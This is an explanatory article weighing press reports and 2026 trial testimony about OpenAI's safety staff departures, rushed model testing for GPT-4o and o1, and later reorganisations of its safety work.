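The change is most misleading in the two October articles, because both also reported that OpenAI had rushed its tests of new products. Readers would naturally assume that the "safety researchers" who had left included the people who ran those tests. Kokotajlo had counted people who worked on the risks of future AGI, and nothing he told Goldman suggests that half of the testers had left.

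## The executives' exits, the rushed tests and the end of the AGI Readiness team

### Three resignations in one day

On 25 September 2024, three OpenAI executives announced that they were leaving: Murati, the chief technology officer; Bob McGrew, by then the chief research officer; and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. None of them was a safety researcher, but safety staff depended on all three. Kahn's sources had said that McGrew turned down the Superalignment team's requests for compute. Zoph ran post-training, in which OpenAI fine-tunes a newly trained model to make its answers more helpful and safer. Kahn and colleagues reported on 1 October that Murati had sometimes delayed a launch, against the commercial teams' wishes, because safety teams wanted more time.

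Altman told staff that the three had decided "independently and amicably" to leave, and that he would oversee the technical staff for the time being. Brockman, the president, had been on leave since August. OpenAI said the leave was entirely his own decision, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told him to take time off, and one of Fortune's sources said he had been "voluntold". Meyer and Goldman pointed out that, with Brockman away, only two of the 11 cofounders, Altman and the researcher Wojciech Zaremba, were still working at OpenAI full-time.

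Fortune gave two different figures for OpenAI's growth. Meyer and Goldman put the staff at 3,500 or more, up from about 750 in November 2023, based on people who listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn. Five days later Kahn and colleagues wrote that the staff had grown from fewer than 800 to nearly 1,800. Goldman worked on both articles, but neither explains the difference. The lower figure is more believable, because anyone can claim an employer on LinkedIn, and the newsletter Obsolete's *End of an Era* gave a similar total of 1,700 that October. Even by the lower figure, more than half of the staff had joined since the board crisis. Many of the new employees came from big technology companies and worked in sales or product management, and one source told Fortune that people at OpenAI now talked less about research and more about products.

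Murati said she was leaving to make time for "my own exploration". Kahn and colleagues suggested that the job had worn her down. They described her as caught between research and commercial teams, handling complaints about Brockman's habit of joining projects uninvited, and under suspicion for her part in the board crisis. Her spokesperson denied that burnout or management problems had influenced her and said she was "coming off big wins". Fortune's sources described these pressures, but the article quotes nobody who said Murati had told them this was why she left.

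### Nine days to test GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text, in a live webcast on 13 May 2024. Google's developer conference opened the next day. Fortune's sources said that OpenAI knew Google would preview a similar model there and chose the date to draw attention away from Google.

Most of the details about the tests come from a single source, who said the safety teams had nine days to assess GPT-4o and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time, the source said, but this time she told them the date could not change. Another source called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards", which broadly supports that account but does not confirm the number of days.

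OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model, and that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process". The first claim is hard to believe because OpenAI held the launch one day before Google's. In the statements Fortune printed, the company did not deny the nine days of testing. But Fortune did not say how long such tests usually took, so its readers could not tell how unusual nine days was. A more serious allegation was that OpenAI launched the model before it had finished and verified all the tests. But the safety team's preliminary assessment was that GPT-4o was safe to launch, so nobody was accusing the company of overruling its testers.

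Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that the Wall Street Journal had already reported "aspects of this timeline", and said multiple sources had independently confirmed them to Fortune. They did not specify which aspects. The nine days may therefore have had better support than the attribution to one person suggests, although the two publications may have talked to some of the same people.

OpenAI rated its models for several kinds of danger and had said it would not release one that scored "high" or "critical" on any of them. It had rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, meaning how well a model can change people's views or get them to do something. The source also said that after the launch, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed the company's threshold and told colleagues that the correct rating might be "high", which should have prevented its release under OpenAI's own rules.

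OpenAI told Fortune that a methodological flaw in the later tests had caused the higher ratings. This confirms the source's claim that there were later tests and that they produced higher ratings. Which tests were right remains in dispute, and Fortune gave no scores or descriptions that would help to settle it. The company also argued that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely. That is a weaker defence, since people whom a chatbot had persuaded of something false might never realise it.

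### The objections to o1

OpenAI released o1, a model designed to be better at reasoning, on 12 September 2024. Kahn and colleagues were the first to report details of an internal argument about it. They wrote near the top of their article that "many OpenAI staff" thought o1 was not ready, but almost all of the account further down comes from one anonymous source. According to this person, some employees found the model too inconsistent and not safe enough, Altman wanted it out quickly to impress potential investors, and the company overruled many of the teams under Murati.

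Zaremba was the only named person in the article who described a dispute over o1. He had posted on X about "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1". His conflict with Zoph was over computing power and took place earlier in the model's development, so it doesn't confirm that anyone objected to the release.

Some of the reported objections were also about quality. The teams thought o1 had not really been made into a product, and the source said the post-training team was still refining it in October, a step OpenAI normally completed before a launch. But the company had so far released only a less capable "preview" and a small version for maths and coding, so the continued work is not surprising. It would be more worrying if OpenAI had left some of the safety training until later, but Fortune did not report what the team still had to do.

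OpenAI answered with a statement from Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, who both served on the board's safety committee. They said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that the company had delivered o1 safely. As committee members they could be expected to know about the tests, though they also shared responsibility for overseeing them. Their statement does not refute the source, because it did not address whether employees had objected, and staff may well have protested about a model that the committee considered safe.

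The account of rushed testing for GPT-4o is much better supported than the other one. It had more than one source, another newspaper had reported parts of it, and OpenAI confirmed the later ratings in its reply.

### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Three weeks later OpenAI lost Brundage, the head of its AGI Readiness team. He announced on 23 October that he would leave that Friday, after more than six years, and that the company was breaking up his team. He explained his decision in a long post, so his own account can be compared unusually directly with Fortune's.

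In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and declined to rank them. He had too little time for research he thought important. He also found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about because so many people now reviewed what OpenAI published. He wanted to be less biased and for others to see him as independent. And he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do.

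Meyer wrote that Brundage's complaint about publishing was that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on his research. Brundage's own account was milder. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write the company's rules, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

Brundage was blunter about AGI readiness: "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready," he wrote, and neither was the world. Meyer quoted this and Brundage's remark that OpenAI's leaders would not find it controversial, but left out his next point, that being ready now is a different question from being on track to be ready in time. Brundage thought the answer to the second question depended on regulation, the company's safety culture and the difficulty of the technical problems. He did not say that OpenAI was off track, and he described recent additions to its board as steps in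 the right direction.

Meyer also suggested that losing the economic research group may have been "a final straw" for Brundage. Brundage's job had once included near-term policy research, Meyer wrote, but OpenAI had given parts of it to senior newcomers, and its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, was now taking over the group. Meyer admitted that the post did not mention this explanation, and Brundage had not yet replied to his questions.

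Brundage's post only slightly supports this theory. He wrote that the economists had been part of AGI Readiness "until recently", so he may have lost them before he decided to leave. But he could also have decided first, and they could have been transferred as a result. He thanked his managers for "increasing responsibilities", which suggests that his job wasn't shrinking, though people tend to be polite in farewell posts, and Altman and Kwon had both commented on a draft of this one.

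Obsolete suggested instead that Brundage's exit might be connected to OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. It also suggested that he might have held back criticism to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from working there. Neither idea has more direct evidence than Meyer's. But Obsolete did publish Brundage's message to his colleagues, in which he warned that OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink" and told them they were obliged to speak up. Kokotajlo had given Goldman a similar warning in August.

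The rest of the AGI Readiness staff moved to other teams. Meyer wrote that Brundage had not specified how, but the post says he was handing some projects to Josh Achiam, who was setting up a new team called Mission Alignment.

### Were the exits about safety?

Meyer placed Brundage in a string of high-profile resignations that year, "many of which were either explicitly or likely related" to OpenAI's changing position on AI safety. The people who left gave these reasons in public:

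| Person | Left in 2024 | Public reason | Criticised OpenAI's approach to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | February | Lost trust in OpenAI to develop its systems safely | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | April | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Yes |
| Sutskever | May | A project that was personal to him | No |
| Leike | May | Disagreed with the company's priorities | Yes |
| Schulman | August | To focus on alignment and technical work | No |
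| Suchir Balaji | August | Thought OpenAI broke copyright law and chatbots did more harm than good | Not the risks of AGI |
| Murati | September | Time for her own exploration | No |
| McGrew and Zoph | September | Decided independently and amicably, according to Altman | No |
| Brundage | October | Independence, time and freedom to publish | Said no lab was ready for AGI |

Only Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike clearly fit "explicitly". Meyer's sentence named only Murati and Sutskever, and neither had publicly blamed the company's handling of safety. It is reasonable to infer that Sutskever left over safety, given the name of his new company, Safe Superintelligence, but the same inference about Murati depends on the anonymous accounts of the strain she was under. Departing executives have good reasons to be discreet, so their silence doesn't prove they were content. Still, Meyer's "many" depends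 mostly on the "likely" cases, which are his own judgement.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had also commented on Brundage's draft, left OpenAI in November 2024 and announced his departure the following January. Nolan quoted him in Fortune as calling the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble", a warning about the whole industry and not just OpenAI.

### The sworn evidence of 2026

Some of the people in this story later testified under oath. Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk had a competing AI company, xAI, and his lawyers chose evidence that suited their case. But unlike Fortune's anonymous sources, the witnesses gave their names and risked prosecution if they lied.

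At the trial, Musk's side called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there. She also worried that the directors who joined after the board crisis lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. When OpenAI closed her team, it let the members look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none in which she could continue the work she wanted to do. She had told colleagues much the same when she left in 2024. Her testimony qualifies the statement that OpenAI had "distributed" the team, because at least one member left the company, and she thought the mission would be hard to achieve without that kind of work.

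The Mendocino Voice's account wrongly implies that OpenAI closed the Superalignment team at the end of 2024, along with Campbell's team. The Superalignment team had ended in May. The mistake could be Campbell's or the reporter's. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers raised the enormous amount of compute that AI development requires. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it but said that the mission did not necessarily need it.

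Murati's recorded deposition was more damaging to Altman. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided one new model did not need this review, Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. She had checked with Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

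The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, which preceded GPT-4o. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert paid by Musk's side, said that no board should accept such conduct, but he was commenting on facts he had been asked to assume. Murati's testimony supports the second half of the allegation, about what Altman said. It is not evidence about the nine days of testing for GPT-4o or the argument over o1, although it makes Fortune's picture of a chief executive impatient with safety procedures more plausible.

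Murati also testified that Altman had undermined her as technology chief and set executives against each other. Her testimony fits Fortune's description of a strained job better than her spokesperson's version did, but it doesn't establish why she resigned. By the time of the trial she was running a competing AI startup, but she also told the court that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared OpenAI would fall apart, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. She would have had little reason to say this if she simply wanted to hurt him.

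In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The claims concerned OpenAI's duties to its charitable mission, and the jurors did not have to decide whether the company had tested any model properly. The verdict therefore does not show that OpenAI's safety work was adequate or that Murati and Campbell were wrong.

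### Who does the safety work in 2026

OpenAI has kept reorganising. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and the company merged safety with research under a new vice president. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team that month. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

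At least three bodies oversee the work: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to all three in October, a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). Fortune also covered the dispute in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

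Outsiders now do some of the checking as well. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.
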